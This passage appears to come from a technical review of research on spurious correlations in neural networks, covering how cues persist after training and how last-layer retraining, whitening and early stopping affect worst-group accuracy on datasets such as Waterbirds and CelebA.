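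They state that the cue score γ_s would fall to zero if the core score γ_c could grow without limit. But minimising their formula for a large fixed γ_c gives a best cue score that approaches half its original value.

| Agreement λ | Strength of push towards core feature | Best cue score before core feature is learned | Best cue score once core score is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
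| 0.9 | 0.36 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 2.94 | 1.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 4.60 | 2.30 |

So in this model, minimising the loss leaves some of a strong cue in place, however well the network has learned the core feature. The cue makes the network slightly more confident on the many examples where the two features agree, which balances the added loss on the few where they disagree. The surviving cue does no harm once the core score is larger than the cue's, because the network then gives the right answer even when the features disagree. With λ = 0.9, this happens when the core score passes about 1.4. Harm is therefore most likely when limited data or early memorisation keeps the core score small.

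Qiu and colleagues also report that separate subnetworks carry the cue and the core feature. The evidence is direct in the tasks with +1s and −1s, where most hidden units with large weights on the cue's entries kept them, while other units gradually developed large weights on the core entries.

The evidence from photographs is weaker. For Waterbirds, the researchers retrained the final layer once to predict the bird and once to predict the background, then counted how many of the 2,048 hidden units had large weights each time. The bird set had 135 units and the background set had 72, and they shared 6, compared with about 5 expected by chance. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces where the task is to predict hair colour and the cue is gender, the sets of 149 and 134 units shared 12, compared with about 10 expected by chance. The small overlaps show that the two features in each dataset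 can be read from mostly different units, but not that training separated the features.

### Retraining only the last layer

If a network has learned the core feature but gives the cue too much weight, changing the weights in its final layer may be enough to correct this. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this idea in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They first trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet on Waterbirds and checked whether it had learned anything about the birds. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on images with a plain grey background. Even when the training set contained no mismatched images, so that the background predicted every label, the figures were 38.4% and 94%.

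ImageNet had probably taught the network a lot about birds. Qiu and colleagues note that networks trained on Waterbirds from random weights fail to learn the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture below. When the top digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new final layer could still identify the lower picture well if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck.

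Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, starts with ordinary training. They then replace the final layer with a new one, fitted to a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from every group, and keep the earlier layers fixed. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the cue is words like "no". In CivilComments, the task is to judge whether a comment is toxic, and the cue is the mention of a demographic group.

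| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages, which weight each group by its share of the training data, fell on every dataset. The cue had been helping on data like the training set, so its survival was good for the average but bad for the other measure of generalisation.

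Qiu and colleagues measured how retraining on balanced data changes the weights. In the product task, the average final-layer weight was 1.58 times as large for core units as for cue units before retraining, and 57 times as large afterwards. The hidden units that computed the cue were unchanged, so the network still computed the cue, but the cue had lost its influence on the network's behaviour.

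Retraining only the final layer has a limited effect. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture. When shape and texture conflicted, they chose the shape in only 21.4% of pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the final layer on images with altered textures, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) examined why the method works. Earlier research had found gains even when the held-out examples were as unbalanced as the training set, which suggested that retraining might remove misleading cues by itself. Hill and colleagues varied the balance of the training and held-out sets separately, keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced. The retrained networks' worst-group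 accuracy closely followed that of networks trained entirely on data with the same balance, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

This is good evidence that the balance of the data determines how far the final layer relies on a cue. It fits less easily with Qiu and colleagues' finding that retraining on the original unbalanced data raised the ratio of core to cue weights from 1.58 to 3.56. The penalties on the final layer may explain the difference, since Qiu and colleagues describe using a heavy one when retraining on training data, while Hill and colleagues used none. A larger ratio also doesn't necessarily change any of the network's answers.

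*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why final layers favour cues. A final layer trained for long enough on separable data approaches the classifier that fits every example with the smallest sum of squared weights. If one feature varies five times as much as another, it needs a fifth of the weight to have the same effect, and so adds a twenty-fifth as much to the sum. Minimising the sum therefore favours cues that vary a lot, even when they are less reliable.

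Whitening rescales the features so that all directions vary equally. Holstege and colleagues tested it on artificial data with a reliable core feature, a cue five times as large that matched 90% of the labels, and many noise features. Without whitening, logistic regression relied on the cue and used the noise features to memorise the exceptions. With whitening, it was almost perfectly accurate on every group as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. Whitening can be applied without knowing what the cue is. The explanation may apply only loosely to real final layers, because Hill and colleagues found that these were still some way from the smallest-weight solution after ten times the usual number of steps. But Holstege and colleagues show that an ordinary penalty on large weights produces a similar preference.

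### Early stopping and longer training

Engineers often stop training when accuracy on held-out data stops improving. This can help when some labels are randomly wrong, because networks tend to learn the true pattern before memorising the errors. If the data contain a misleading cue, however, early stopping can end training when the network relies on that cue most. Qiu and colleagues found that retraining the final layer improved accuracy most early in training, when the core feature was weak compared with the cue. Kirichenko and colleagues report that deep feature reweighting doesn't need early stopping.

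Longer training helps only under some conditions. The networks that eventually learned the core feature at λ = 0.99 received new examples throughout training, including exceptions they had not memorised. On fixed datasets, Qiu and colleagues found that strong cues led to worse final performance. Once a network has memorised the exceptions in its dataset, further training on the same data does little to help it learn the core feature. Adding new exceptions is then likely to help more than training for longer.

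More data can also make generalisation worse. Marty and colleagues identify cases where the reliable feature is simple and the misleading cue is complex. A small training set can then keep the learner from relying on the misleading cue, because it doesn't contain enough evidence to justify the extra complexity. Early stopping might help for a similar reason, but their theory is about the amount of data and doesn't establish this.

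Some methods instead use early stopping to find the exceptions. They train a first network briefly, assuming that it learns only the cue, then train a second network with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Qiu and colleagues found that this identified the exceptions well when the cue was much simpler than the core feature, as in Waterbirds, but failed on harder cues because the networks learned both features at the same time. In one test, the core feature distinguished cats from dogs and the cue distinguished trucks from cars. The overlap between the selected examples and the true exceptions, as a share of all examples in either set, stayed below 0.5 at every stopping point. A second network trained with the best selection reached a worst-group accuracy of only 53%.

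The choice of held-out data therefore matters more than any fixed number of epochs. On CelebA, ordinary training gave 95.3% average accuracy but 46.9% on the worst group, so someone watching only the average would have had no reason to train differently. A small held-out set with enough examples from the rare groups would reveal the problem. One could then retrain the final layer on part of that set and keep the rest for testing.
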